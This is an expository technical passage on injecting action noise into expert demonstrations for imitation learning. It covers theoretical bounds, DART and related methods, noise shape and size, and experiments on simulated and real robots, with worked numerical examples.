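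Recording the intended action does not fully solve the problem for policies that predict several actions at once. Suppose the broom is upright and the policy must predict the next two actions. The first intended action is 0. The second is −0.21 if the noise pushes the tilt to 0.3, and +0.21 if it pushes the tilt to −0.3. The same starting state therefore has contradictory labels for the second action, because the expert is responding to an unpredictable push. Zhang and colleagues warn that with long action sequences, the noise turns useful exploration into uncertainty about the target.

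### The guarantee

Zhang and colleagues' theorem relates two errors. The *trajectory error* measures how far the learned policy strays when it runs. The policy and the expert start from the same state, and at each step one adds the squared distance between their states to the squared distance between their actions, counting at most 1 per step. The trajectory error is the expected total over T steps. The *error on the mixed data* is the expected total, also over T steps, of the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's intended action in demonstrations of which half are clean. This is what behaviour cloning minimises. The theorem is

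trajectory error ≤ C · (T/σ²) · error on the mixed data

The constant C depends on how stable the expert's closed loop is and on how steep and curved the functions are, but not on T. The factor here grows in proportion to T, whereas in the worst case without noise it was at least of order 2ᵀ.

The dynamics, the expert and the learned policy must be smooth. The expert must also stabilise the system, be deterministic and react only to the current state. σ must stay below a limit that shrinks as the dynamics and policies become more sharply curved. Within this limit, doubling σ divides the factor T/σ² by four, but the error on the mixed data may rise because the policy has to fit the expert over a wider range of states.

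The theory also requires bounded noise. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it will occasionally push the system outside the region where the approximations hold. The proofs hold for any bounded noise that averages zero and acts on every motor, so redrawing any Gaussian sample above a fixed size would satisfy them. Relying on the motor limits to bound the noise would not, because clipping can shift its average away from zero. If the intended action is 0.9, the limit is 1 and the noise is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, the executed action is either 1.0 or 0.6, which averages 0.8 instead of 0.9.

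### How the noise reveals the policy's slope

The proof starts from stability. In the broom example, if the learned policy's action differs from the expert's by at most 0.5δ at every tilt up to size δ, then a tilt that starts below δ never exceeds δ, because each step halves the tilt and the policy's error adds at most 0.5δ. The argument therefore requires the learned policy to closely match the expert throughout a narrow tube around the expert's path.

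Clean demonstrations cannot ensure this. If the broom starts upright and nothing disturbs it, the recordings contain only zeros, and every gain k fits them perfectly, including k = 0, which lets the broom fall.

Noise provides the missing information. Let D(x) be the difference between the learned policy and the expert at state x, and let p be a point on the expert's path. If the noise moves the state by a small amount h, then

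D(p + h) ≈ D(p) + D′(p)·h

where D′(p) is the difference in slope. The deviations h average roughly zero, so the average squared error on the noisy data is about D(p)² + D′(p)²·v, where v is the variance of h. A policy with a small error on these data must therefore have nearly the right slope. Specifically, D′(p)² can be no larger than the average squared error divided by v.

The 1/σ² in the theorem comes from this step, because v is proportional to σ². In the broom example, the added noise contributes v = 1.33σ². If the policy's typical error on the noisy data is 0.01, its slope can be wrong by at most 0.087 with σ = 0.1, and by at most 0.029 with σ = 0.3.

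With several state variables, the learner needs an accurate slope only in some directions. In directions where the controllability Gramian is small, the noisy demonstrations contain little information about the slope, but the policy's own errors also barely build up. For example, if deviations in one such direction stay below a hundredth of δ and no policy has a slope above 1 in magnitude, two policies' slopes can differ by at most 2. Their actions then differ by at most about 2 per cent of δ, which is small enough to stay within the tube.

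### Why some demonstrations should stay clean

Training on noisy demonstrations alone leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Zhang and colleagues show this with a system whose next state is x + u, where x is the current state, which has many dimensions, and u is the action. The expert chooses u = −x. Without noise, the expert reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, the expert still cancels the whole state at each step, so the next state equals the noise just added to the action.

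If every push has length exactly σ, every recorded state after the first is at least σ from zero. Suppose a second policy matches the expert except within σ/2 of zero, where it has a small bump. Both policies fit the noisy data perfectly, so no algorithm can tell from the data which one produced it. But when the second policy runs without noise, the state reaches zero and the bump moves it away again.

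The height of the bump depends on how sharply a policy may curve. If the slope can change by at most M per unit of distance, a bump that fits inside a radius of σ/2 can reach a height on the order of Mσ². The squared error is therefore of order M²σ⁴. Halving σ divides this error by 16, but recording more noisy demonstrations does not reduce it.

Pushes of varying length sometimes land near zero and reveal the bump. Zhang and colleagues show that the probability of this never happening is at least 1 − n·exp(−√d), where n is the number of demonstrations and d is the number of action dimensions. Ignoring constants, that is about 95 per cent with 100 dimensions and 1,000 demonstrations. With HalfCheetah's six motors, the bound is uninformative beyond about a dozen demonstrations. The problem may therefore be milder than the worst case for a robot with few motors.

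One clean demonstration is enough to tell the two policies apart, because its tilt is always exactly zero. More generally, the clean data determine the policy's action on the expert's path, while the noisy data determine its slope around the path. The slope only has to be accurate enough to keep the loop stable. Suppose a cloned broom policy has a gain of −0.6 instead of −0.7 and also pushes by a small constant g when the broom is upright. Its tilt settles at 2.5g, compared with 2g if the gain were correct. As clean data reduce g toward zero, the tilt also goes to zero, even though the gain is still wrong.

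This also changes the best choice of σ. Zhang and colleagues' bound for noisy data alone contains the sum e/σ² + σ², where e is the error on the data. With e = 0.0001 and all constants set to 1, the sum is smallest at σ = 0.1, where it is 0.02, and rises to 0.09 at σ = 0.3. The bound for the mixture contains only the first term, which is 0.001 at σ = 0.3 and keeps shrinking as σ grows, so the noise can be as large as smoothness allows.

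The proof also gives a more detailed bound with two parts. One is proportional to the error on clean demonstrations and does not grow with T. The other is T times the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the squared error on the mixed data exceeds a threshold proportional to σ². Once there are enough noisy demonstrations to make such large errors very rare, the first part dominates, so the exact share of clean demonstrations should matter little.

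### Results on simulated runners

Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on HalfCheetah with 300-step demonstrations. For each setting, they trained five networks and evaluated them on 100 new runs.

The first experiment kept half of the demonstrations clean and set σ to 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 for the rest. Larger noise improved performance as long as the expert could tolerate it, and with enough noise the policies did about as well as those from DAgger and DART. This fits the theory for mixed data, whereas the older bound would have favoured very small noise.

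Next they fixed σ at 0.5 and varied the share of clean demonstrations, testing 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent. Mixing clean and noisy demonstrations helped, but the share made little difference once the data included enough noisy ones. Policies trained only on noisy data therefore had no large lasting disadvantage, which is consistent with the σ⁴ error being a worst case.

The limit on σ was clearer in Humanoid, a simulated walking figure whose run ends when it falls over. Zhang and colleagues tried σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, choosing the largest value so that the expert's falls would reduce the number of recorded steps by about 20 per cent. Action chunking, which helps when the dynamics are stable, performed very badly on HalfCheetah, where adding noise to the expert's actions worked.

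In all of these experiments, the expert was a trained neural network running in deterministic mode. Its actions depended only on the current state and were unaffected by fatigue, so the tests come close to the theorem's assumptions, which real experts often don't meet.

### Experts whose actions change abruptly

Smoothness can fail when a tiny change in the state completely changes the expert's action, or a tiny change in the action completely changes the result. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, prove a guarantee that does not assume smoothness and relies instead on the smoothing effect of the noise.

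Suppose the kart is near the edge, and any steering command above 0.50 sends it off the track and loses 100 points. The expert steers at 0.495 and stays on. A cloned policy that outputs 0.505 differs by only 0.01 but loses the 100 points. Now add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to both commands. The expert goes off the track 48 per cent of the time and the policy 52 per cent, so the same error lowers the expected score by only about 4 points. Averaging a function over noise in this way is called *convolution*. Maran and colleagues show that convolution with Gaussian noise turns any function with values between −Q and Q into one whose slope is at most Q/σ.

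Their theorem measures performance by the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value for some γ below 1. If Q is the largest size the policy's return can have from any state and first action, then

return of noisy expert − return of noisy policy ≤ Q/(σ(1 − γ)) · average difference between their intended actions

The average is over the states that the noisy expert visits. (This form is for deterministic policies. For random ones, a distance between the two distributions of actions replaces the difference.)

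Without noise, the best general bound Maran and colleagues could prove is proportional to the policy's error raised to a power p, which can be tiny. In the broom example with γ = 0.99, p would be about 0.014, so halving the policy's error would lower the bound by only 1 per cent, whereas with noise it would halve the bound. The broom behaves far better than the noise-free bound suggests, because that bound doesn't account for the expert's stabilising effect.

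The guarantee compares a noisy policy with a noisy expert, and noise can make the expert worse. In the kart example, the noise shrinks the gap between them to 4 points but makes the expert fall off almost half the time. To test how much noise hurts experts in practice, Maran and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the actions of nine trained experts, three in each of three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a rocket and walking on two legs. In at least seven of the nine cases, performance did not drop significantly even when σ was close to the largest action the motors allow. Together with the falls in Humanoid, this suggests that tolerance for noise depends heavily on the task and the expert.

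### Experts who act from memory

Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the expert's action depends only on the current state, but people also act on what they remember, which makes them *non-Markovian* experts. Someone fitting a gear onto a shaft might line it up, pause to check it and then push. The camera image stays the same throughout the pause, even though the expert's next action changes from waiting to pushing.

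Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, studied how pauses in demonstrations affect cloning. Many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. If the expert paused for ten steps, those frames don't show whether the policy is on step two or step ten, so both waiting and moving are consistent with the demonstrations. Policies trained on such data would hover over a part and line it up repeatedly until time ran out.

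Noise cannot remove this ambiguity. It adds demonstrations from new states, but the expert's actions there still depend on something the policy does not receive. Zeng and colleagues found the same limit when they corrected the policies directly. In each of three rounds, they let the policy run until it failed and added 40 expert corrections. The corrections mostly fixed basic errors such as missed insertions, but the cycles of waiting and realigning remained.

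Zeng and colleagues also tested the recipe itself on a simulated task of picking up a table leg, inserting it into the table top and screwing it in. Their expert was a program designed to imitate human habits. It followed a hidden plan, waited up to 16 steps before moving on, and repeated its alignment movements. They kept between 60 and 90 per cent of the demonstrations clean and varied the noise by a factor of 16. At the highest setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, compared with commanded movements of 25 millimetres.

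Moderate settings raised the success rate, both when the policy chose a new action at every step and when it executed eight or more actions between observations. Success fell when the noise was too small or too large, or when too few demonstrations were clean. The share of clean demonstrations therefore mattered more here than in HalfCheetah, though the tasks differ in too many ways to say why.

A gripper's velocity normally helps predict what the expert will do next, but with action noise it also reflects the latest random push, a complication that would affect many real robots. Zeng and colleagues therefore removed velocity from the policy's input and gave the policy only one camera frame. Their expert, a program, never returned to an earlier stage of the task. If a push moved the leg back just after the expert had switched from aligning to inserting, the expert kept inserting, so similar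 positions had different labels. Zeng and colleagues expected this effect to be small because the pushes were small.

Giving the policy a longer memory addresses the ambiguity more directly. With 1,000 demonstrations from the same program and no added noise, a policy that received 12 to 20 frames succeeded in 93.2 per cent of runs. The best policy with two frames succeeded in 90.6 per cent, and only by carrying out six actions at a time. But a longer history also contains more of the random pushes, so it may be difficult to combine with action noise.

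Researchers disagree about how much compounding errors matter when data are plentiful. Zhang and colleagues found that committing to several actions at a time helped even when the expert was deterministic and reacted only to the current state, which suggests that it helps by reducing compounding errors. Zeng and colleagues saw the same benefit with 100 demonstrations, but with 200 or more, such policies did best when they reacted at every step. They suggest that Zhang and colleagues either used too little data or got their result because of their expert, which succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time. Keeping only the successful demonstrations can make the recorded behaviour depend on the past. If Zeng and colleagues are right, action noise is most useful when demonstrations are scarce.

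### Experts with an unsteady hand

The remaining assumption is that the expert is deterministic. If the expert's own hand trembles, the computer can record only the resulting action, not the intended one, so every label is noisy. The effect of this noise depends on how the policy learns from the labels.

With the squared loss, the noise averages out in principle. Let the expert mean to do a* in some state but actually do a* + ε, where ε averages zero and has variance σ². The expected loss of a policy that outputs u is

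E(u − a* − ε)² = (u − a*)² + σ²

The second term doesn't depend on u, so the best output is still a*. But the noise slows learning, as in the broom example, where the gain error stayed near 0.04.

This argument requires the noise to average zero in every state, and it doesn't if the tremor persists from one step to the next. The current push is then correlated with the tilt, so the actions recorded during a tilt to the right include, on average, a push to the right, and the policy learns that push too.

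For noise with σ = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, the formulas from the previous section give a covariance of 0.147 between the tilt and the current push, and a tilt variance of 0.320. Their ratio, 0.46, is the bias in the learned gain. The policy therefore learns a gain of about −0.24 instead of −0.7, close to the −0.2 at which the broom becomes unstable. Under the learned policy, a tilt takes about 17 steps to halve instead of one. More data will not help, because every recording has the same bias. Correlated noise would cause no bias if the intended actions were recorded.

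Diffusion policies and other generative policies behave differently because they learn the whole distribution of the expert's actions. A well-trained one therefore reproduces the noise in its labels when it runs. For example, a broom policy that copies independent noise of σ = 0.3 has a tilt spread of 0.351, compared with 0.058 from the natural disturbance alone. Averaging 16 sampled actions at each step would reduce the spread to about 0.10. But averaging is dangerous if the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, because the average action leads straight into it.

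A little copied noise may be harmless. For a gear-insertion task, Zeng and colleagues added a small amount of Gaussian noise to a scripted expert's actions, both as executed and as recorded, because flawless insertions would have covered too few states. The diffusion policies trained on these demonstrations did best when they chose a new action at every step, even though each choice could add a new sample of the copied noise.

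## How to choose the size and shape of the noise

Noise that is too weak hardly widens the range of recorded states, and noise that is too strong makes the expert fail. If the robot has several motors, the noise also has a shape. All the motors could receive independent noise of the same strength, which engineers call *isotropic* noise. Or the shoulder could receive more noise than the wrist, or the noise could always turn two joints together. A covariance matrix Σ describes each of these cases. Its trace (tr Σ), the sum of the variances on its diagonal, measures the overall size.

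### Noise that imitates the learner's errors

DART, by Laskey and colleagues, was the first systematic method for choosing Σ. Its premise is that the noise should resemble the errors the trained policy will make. If a kart policy will missteer by about 0.1, the expert's steering should also be off by about 0.1, so that the recordings contain the states the policy will reach.

A bound makes this precise. Scale the policy's error at each step to lie between 0 and 1, and add it up over T steps. Then

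|total error on noisy demonstrations − total error when the policy runs| ≤ T · √(KL/2)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned policy's trajectories and the noisy expert's. For each trajectory the learned policy produces, we divide its probability under the learned policy by its probability under the noisy expert and take the logarithm. KL is the average of this logarithm over the policy's trajectories. It is zero if the two behave identically, and large if the policy often does things the noisy expert rarely does.

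The proof has two steps. The average of a quantity between 0 and T can differ between two distributions by at most T times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by √(KL/2).

The starting states and the dynamics are the same for the expert and the policy, so they cancel in the ratio and only the actions remain. Reducing KL therefore means choosing noise under which the policy's actions are probable. For a single action with error e, this amounts to minimising the average of

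ln σ + e²/(2σ²)

The second term is large if the noise is too narrow to produce the policy's errors. The first term grows if the noise is so wide that most of it falls on actions the policy never takes. The expression is smallest when σ² equals the average of e². If that average is 0.02, the expression equals 1.00 at σ = 0.05, −1.46 at σ = 0.14 and 0.01 at σ = 1.

Nobody knows the final policy's errors before the data exist, so DART works in rounds:

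1. The expert records some demonstrations with the current noise.
2. The computer trains a policy on all demonstrations so far.
3. At each recorded state, it subtracts the expert's intended action from the policy's action. The result is the error vector eₜ.
4. It computes a new covariance from these errors, rescales it, and uses it in the next round.

The covariance is the average outer product of the errors:

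Σ̂ = average of eₜeₜᵀ

With two actions, eₜeₜᵀ is a 2 × 2 matrix with the squared errors on the diagonal and their product in the other two places. Suppose a policy controls two joints. On half of the steps it misses the first joint's command by +0.2 or −0.2 and gets the second right. On the other half it misses the second by +0.1 or −0.1 and gets the first right. The diagonal entries are then ½ · 0.04 = 0.02 and ½ · 0.01 = 0.005, and the others are zero:

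Σ̂ = diag(0.02, 0.005)

These errors are probably smaller than the ones the policy will make on its own, because the computer measures them in states that the expert visited. DART therefore rescales the matrix:

Σ = α/(T · tr Σ̂) · Σ̂

Here α is a guess at the final policy's total squared error over T steps. With T = 100, the estimate in the example gives a total of 100 × 0.025 = 2.5. If the engineer expects three times as much error, α is 7.5 and the noise covariance becomes diag(0.06, 0.015). The standard deviations rise by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7, from 0.14 and 0.07 to 0.24 and 0.12.

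The formula can also produce noise that is much stronger in some directions than in others. If the policy's errors were always (0.2, 0.1) or (−0.2, −0.1), the noise would always move both joints in a two-to-one ratio, and the expert would never have to correct one joint alone. The formula also doesn't subtract the average error, so a policy that always steers 0.1 too far to the left leads to noise that pushes left and right equally often, and half of the pushes simulate an error the policy doesn't make.

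### What the proof leaves open

Laskey and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise improves the bound whenever the learned policy makes some error. Without noise, a deterministic expert has zero probability of taking any action but its own. A learned policy that deviates at all can produce trajectories the expert never could, so the probability ratio in KL has a zero in the denominator and KL is infinite. Gaussian noise gives every action a positive probability density, which makes KL finite and therefore smaller.

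This argument applies equally to σ = 0.001, 0.3 or 30, so it does not help choose a noise level. Strictly speaking, it also requires some randomness in the learned policy, because a deterministic policy picks one exact value, which has probability zero under a Gaussian, and KL stays infinite.

If the expert and the policy both run with noise of size σ, an error of e adds e²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence at each step. With e = 0.1 and T = 100 steps, the total KL divergence is 5.6 at σ = 0.3. The bound is then 167, which is useless because the total error cannot exceed 100. At σ = 1 the bound falls to 50, and it keeps falling as σ grows, even if the expert can no longer do the task. Matching the noise to the learner's errors therefore has to be justified by experiments.

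### Tests with programs and with people

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four walking and running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The expert for each task was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. To make imitation harder, they gave the learner only 50 state–action pairs from each demonstration. They set the noise from the learner's errors on demonstrations held out from training, without rescaling it.

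DART performed as well as DAgger on all four tasks. Plain behaviour cloning and a version of DAgger that retrains less often did worse on Walker and Humanoid. The reward lost while collecting data differed most on Humanoid, which has 376 state variables and 17 actions. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by 5 per cent, while DAgger had to run half-trained policies that earned over 80 per cent less than the expert. On a real robot, a loss that large could mean many falls. DART also needed about a third of DAgger's computing time because it did not retrain after every demonstration.

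The second test used four people with robotics experience and a real robot, a Toyota HSR. The robot had to use its camera to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard, pushing other groceries out of the way. Each person recorded 10 demonstrations without noise, then 30 more under each of three conditions: no noise, noise with three times the estimated covariance (α = 3 in the paper), and noise with six times the estimated covariance (α = 6). The order of the conditions varied from person to person. Each final policy learned from 40 demonstrations and ran 20 times.

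Policies trained without noise succeeded in 49 per cent of runs, compared with 79 per cent at α = 3 and 72 per cent at α = 6. The reported 62 per cent improvement is relative, and the absolute gain is 30 percentage points. Laskey and colleagues suggest that α = 6 may have been too much noise for the human experts. With about 80 runs per condition, however, the 7-point gap between the two noise levels is only about one standard error, so this test does not show which is better.

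### Isotropic or shaped noise

In the same simulations, Laskey and colleagues found that isotropic noise worked badly and led to unsafe policies. Zhang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion eight years later. Their isotropic noise matched DART and DAgger on HalfCheetah and did as well or better on Humanoid. They attribute DART's weaker results on Humanoid to shaping the covariance too aggressively.

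Most of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the noise. The isotropic noise in the DART experiments had an identity covariance matrix, so its standard deviation was 1 in every motor. On HalfCheetah, about a third of the random pushes were larger than the strongest command a motor accepts. Zhang and colleagues instead fixed the length of the whole noise vector and spread it over all motors.

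| Task | Noise | Standard deviation per motor | Trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 6 motors | Isotropic, DART experiments | 1 | 6 | Poor |
| | Random shapes, DART experiments | about 0.29 | 0.5 | As good as DART |
| | Isotropic, Zhang and colleagues' largest | 0.41 | 1 | As good as DART |
| Humanoid, 17 motors | Isotropic, DART experiments | 1 | 17 | Poor |
| | Random shapes, DART experiments | about 0.17 | 0.5 | As good as DART |
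| | Isotropic, Zhang and colleagues' largest | 0.06 | 0.06 | Up to this size, as good as DART or better |

On Humanoid, the noise that failed was about 16 times as strong per motor as the strongest noise in the later experiments.

The rows with random shapes come from another experiment in the DART paper, which supports this explanation. Laskey and colleagues drew covariance matrices at random, without regard to the learner's errors, and scaled them to a trace of 0.005, 0.5 or 5 (10 for Humanoid). Policies trained with noise at 0.5 did as well as those trained with DART, while noise that was too weak or too strong could cause much higher errors. The failure of isotropic noise at a trace of 6 or 17 is therefore weak evidence about its shape, because noise of roughly that size could do badly in any shape.

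Zhang and colleagues also kept half of their demonstrations clean, in line with their theorem, whereas the isotropic baseline in the DART experiments added noise throughout. They tried several noise levels, while the baseline used one untuned level. DART has the advantage of estimating a suitable level from the learner's errors, though α is still a guess.

The shape might also matter little because even isotropic noise spreads the states most in the directions where a policy's errors build up most, as the Gramian shows. But isotropic noise is only practical if every motor can tolerate the same amount. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may not suit highly dexterous robots, where a push that hardly affects the shoulder could make the fingers drop the object.

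### Experts with more than one good action

DART treats every difference between the policy and the expert as an error that the noise should imitate. This makes the noise too large when the expert has several good options. Suppose an expert sweeps two boxes off a table, one on the left and one on the right, in either order. From the middle, the expert's first move is −1 or +1 with equal probability. A policy that can output only one action minimises squared loss by outputting 0, which is between the boxes. Its error is 1 at every such step, so DART sets the noise variance to 1, even though both of the expert's moves were precise.

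*Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Sasaki et al., 2021) addresses this with a policy that can hold several actions for the same state. The policy combines up to five Gaussian processes, models that predict a value with a margin of uncertainty. The method estimates which process each recorded action belongs to, and fits the policy and the noise level together. In the example, one process would learn −1 and another +1. If the expert's moves scatter by 0.1 around these values, the noise variance is about 0.01 instead of 1.

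In their simulations, the single-action policy reached neither box and led to noise that Oh and colleagues call excessive and potentially unsafe. The noise for the multi-action policy stayed small. They then had a person guide a real UR3 robot arm to sweep two objects off a table in random order. Each method learned from ten demonstrations, and its success rate comes from 100 test runs:

| | Without noise | With fitted noise |
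|---|---|---|
| One action per state | 7% | 18% |
| Several actions per state | 51% | 91% |

Noise improved the flexible policy by 40 points but the other by only 11. Good recovery data help little if the policy averages two correct actions into a wrong one.

Poor demonstrations cause a related problem, because the recoveries from the noise are then poor too. In *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement*, Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) weight each demonstration by how well it achieved the task. Both the policy and the noise then depend mainly on the good demonstrations, though the weaker ones still contribute. They tested this on digging, in simulation and with a real robot, and report policies that achieve more and are more stable when the demonstrations vary in quality.

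### Pushing the expert towards danger

Gaussian noise pushes in random directions, but some errors matter much more than others. If a robot is walking past a pillar, an error towards the pillar causes a collision, while an error away from it only delays the robot slightly. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) therefore choose the push deliberately in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*. At each step, a computer simulates hundreds of possible command sequences, finds the ones that keep the robot furthest from obstacles, and pushes in the opposite direction. The strength of the push varies at random up to a fixed limit. As with action noise, the recording contains the action the expert intended.

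They compared deliberate pushes towards obstacles with other kinds of noise on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk between pillars. Gaussian and uniform noise improved neither safety nor the success rate, DART helped somewhat, and the deliberate pushes did best. One likely reason is that independent random pushes partly cancel, while pushes towards the same pillar add up. Under random noise, a cautious expert that keeps well clear of the pillars may therefore never come close to one.

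Plain noise did help in a simulated car race, where a small push at high speed moves the car a long way. On a track not used in training, the car drove an average of 26 metres after training without noise, 43 with uniform noise, 49 with Gaussian noise and 68 with deliberate pushes. Random noise therefore works better when it can take the expert to places where recovery is difficult.

For the four-legged robot, stronger pushes also made the learned policy safer within the tested range. When pushes were limited to 30 per cent of the command range, the policy collided in 37 per cent of runs. The collision rate fell to 34 per cent at a limit of 50 per cent, and to 19 per cent at a limit of 70 per cent. Qiu and colleagues warn that beyond some point, stronger pushes put the robot in states it cannot recover from, so the policy learns less from the demonstrations. *SAFE-GIL* (2024), which describes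 an earlier method of this kind, reports that larger disturbances improved safety but somewhat reduced task performance.

The method needs a simulator and a way to measure the distance to danger, and steering a real machine towards obstacles during recording would be risky. Qiu and colleagues recorded their demonstrations in simulation, then tested the policy on a small real quadrotor. It completed 9 of 12 real flights without a collision, compared with 3 of 12 for plain behaviour cloning.

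### The burden on human experts

Adding noise to the expert's commands makes demonstrating harder for people, who have to work against it, but not for a program. Laskey and colleagues argue that DART is still easier for people than DAgger because the demonstrations stay close to the expert's normal path.

Precise tasks leave less room for noise. In *Grasping with Chopsticks*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2020) had a person remotely control a robot arm that picks up small objects with chopsticks. They tried noise that moved a joint by no more than 0.35 degrees 95 per cent of the time. Even with noise this small, the expert needed 43 per cent more time to collect the data, and the success rate fell by 18 per cent.

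DART adds to this burden because the expert has to work under noise in every round. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) also points out that a poor guess for α means repeating the process. One compromise, used in *LazyDAgger* (2021), is to add noise only while a person has taken over from the robot. The noise is isotropic, and the engineer sets its strength by hand.

### Adding the noise after recording

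The expert can work undisturbed if the computer adds the noise after the demonstration. The computer shifts a recorded state slightly and pairs the shifted state with an action that leads back. Since nobody demonstrated that action, the computer has to calculate it.

Ke and colleagues kept the recorded action, which is the simplest possible rule. This works for their robot because its action is a target position. Suppose the chopsticks are at 10.0 cm and the recorded action is "go to 10.5 cm". If the computer shifts the state to 9.8 cm and keeps the same target, the robot has to move 0.7 cm instead of 0.5 cm, and the extra 0.2 cm exactly corrects the shift.

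The same rule would be harmful if the action were a force, as with the balancing broom, where the expert pushes by −0.7 times the tilt. Keeping the old push for a shifted tilt teaches the policy that the push hardly depends on the tilt. If V is the variance of the recorded tilts and η the standard deviation of the shifts, the learned gain is

k = −0.7 · V/(V + η²)

With clean demonstrations, V = 0.0033, and shifts of η = 0.1 weaken the gain to −0.175. The broom needs a gain below −0.2 to stay up, so it falls. Ke and colleagues make the same point about robots that receive torque commands, for which their assumption doesn't hold.

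They recorded 500 successful demonstrations for each of three objects, a small cube and two balls. During training, they added a little Gaussian noise to 20 per cent of the states in each batch. The average success rate over 75 test runs rose from 44 to 72 per cent. The whole gain came from the balls, since the policy already picked up the cube in 92 per cent of runs. A further method, which copied the most similar recorded actions whenever the robot strayed too far from the data, raised the average to 80 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the human expert.

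A dynamics model can supply corrections without assuming that actions are target positions. *Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels* (2024) describes a method that learns to predict how far each action moves the state. If a recorded action moves a gripper forward by 0.3 cm from 5.0 cm, the method then creates a new example at 4.7 cm with the same action, because that action should bring the gripper back to about 5.0 cm. This requires the action to have nearly the same effect in both places, so the method limits the learned model's slope and discards an example if the slope times the size of the shift exceeds a threshold.

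*CCIL* (2023) treats such computed examples as if the expert had provided them, though it notes that the real demonstrations could be given more weight. It also notes that the method may not find every correction. These computed examples contain no new observations of how the system responds to an action, so they can help a policy but not a dynamics model.

### Less noise as the policy improves

Wang and Kantor add noise after recording and, like DART, match it to the learner's errors. In each round, a diffusion policy runs until it is about to collide or gets stuck, and the expert then takes over briefly without any noise. The computer estimates suitable noise from these recordings, shifts the recorded states by that noise, and computes a smooth path from each shifted state back to the recording. Computing these paths is fairly easy because the actions are joint positions.

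As in DART, the shape of the noise comes from the difference between the policy's predicted actions along the recording and the expert's actions. The size comes from simulation instead of DART's guess for α. The computer simulates 13 blends of expert and policy, from almost pure expert to mostly policy, and measures how far from the recorded path each one settles. It then fits a curve to these distances and extends it to the pure policy. Simulating the pure policy would be less useful because it may take a different route around an obstacle, and the distance between two good routes doesn't measure error.

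They tested the method on a simulated three-joint arm that reaches for targets in a cluttered plane, with a path-planning program as the expert. The policy started with 500 demonstrations and a success rate of 68 per cent. The table gives the success rate in per cent after each round. The unit for σ is the typical distance a joint moves in one step.

| Noise added to the recorded states | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
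|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| Isotropic, σ = 2 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Isotropic, σ = 4 | 82.7 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| Isotropic, σ = 8 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| Isotropic, σ = 12 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Isotropic, σ = 16 | 83.2 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Estimated from the policy | 82.0 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 89.3 |

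The best noise level fell as the policy improved. In all five repetitions of the experiment, it was between 8 and 16 in the first round and between 2 and 4 by the fourth. By the fifth round, noise of 12 or 16 was worse than none. This agrees with DART's formula, in which smaller errors lead to smaller noise.

The estimated noise raised the success rate by an average of 2.8 points over no noise, and came within 2 points of the best fixed level. However, the estimates stayed between 3.9 and 5.1 instead of following the decline, so the method did about as well as a constant σ = 4. Its benefit is that it avoids having to try five noise levels to find that constant.

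The shape of the noise again mattered little. Averaging the estimates over all recordings made the noise closer to isotropic, and the averaged noise did slightly better than noise whose shape changed at every step.

A second test, in a photorealistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, gives weaker evidence. After one round, the success rate was 69 per cent with estimated noise and 57 per cent without. After two rounds, the rates were 63 and 58 per cent, a gap no larger than the uncertainty. The computer had shifted the joint positions but reused the original camera images, so the images no longer matched the positions exactly.

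The falling noise level seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' advice to make the noise as large as smoothness allows, no matter how good the policy is. The advice may differ because the recovery actions come from different sources. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the expert reacts to a real push, so the recorded action is right at any distance the expert can handle. Wang and Kantor compute the way back with a simple rule, which is probably less reliable over longer distances, especially among obstacles. An early policy makes large errors and may benefit even from rough corrections, while a good policy has less to gain from them because it rarely strays far.

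## What a dynamics model learns about the effect of actions

A dynamics model has to predict the results of actions the expert would not have chosen, but recordings of an undisturbed expert, however long, may contain no information about those results. Action noise provides this information, as long as the recordings include the actions the system actually carried out.

### Why expert data can leave the effect of actions unknown

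In the broom example, a = 1.2 describes what the tilt x does by itself, and b = 1 describes how far a push u moves it. The expert always pushes by u = −0.7x, so with the natural disturbance w, every recorded step follows

next x = (a − 0.7b)·x + w

A learner can work out from the recordings that a − 0.7b is 0.5, but it can't work out a and b separately, because every pair with a = 0.5 + 0.7b fits equally well. The true pair (1.2, 1) fits, but so do (0.5, 0), in which pushing has no effect and the broom rights itself, and (−0.2, −1), in which a push to the left moves the broom to the right.

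The three models make these predictions for the next tilt when the current tilt is 0.3:

| Model (a, b) | Expert's push, −0.21 | No push | Stronger push, −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1), true | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| (−0.2, −1) | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.24 |

If nobody touches the broom for ten steps, the true model predicts a tilt of 1.86 and the second model predicts 0.0003. An agent that relied on the second model would let the broom fall.

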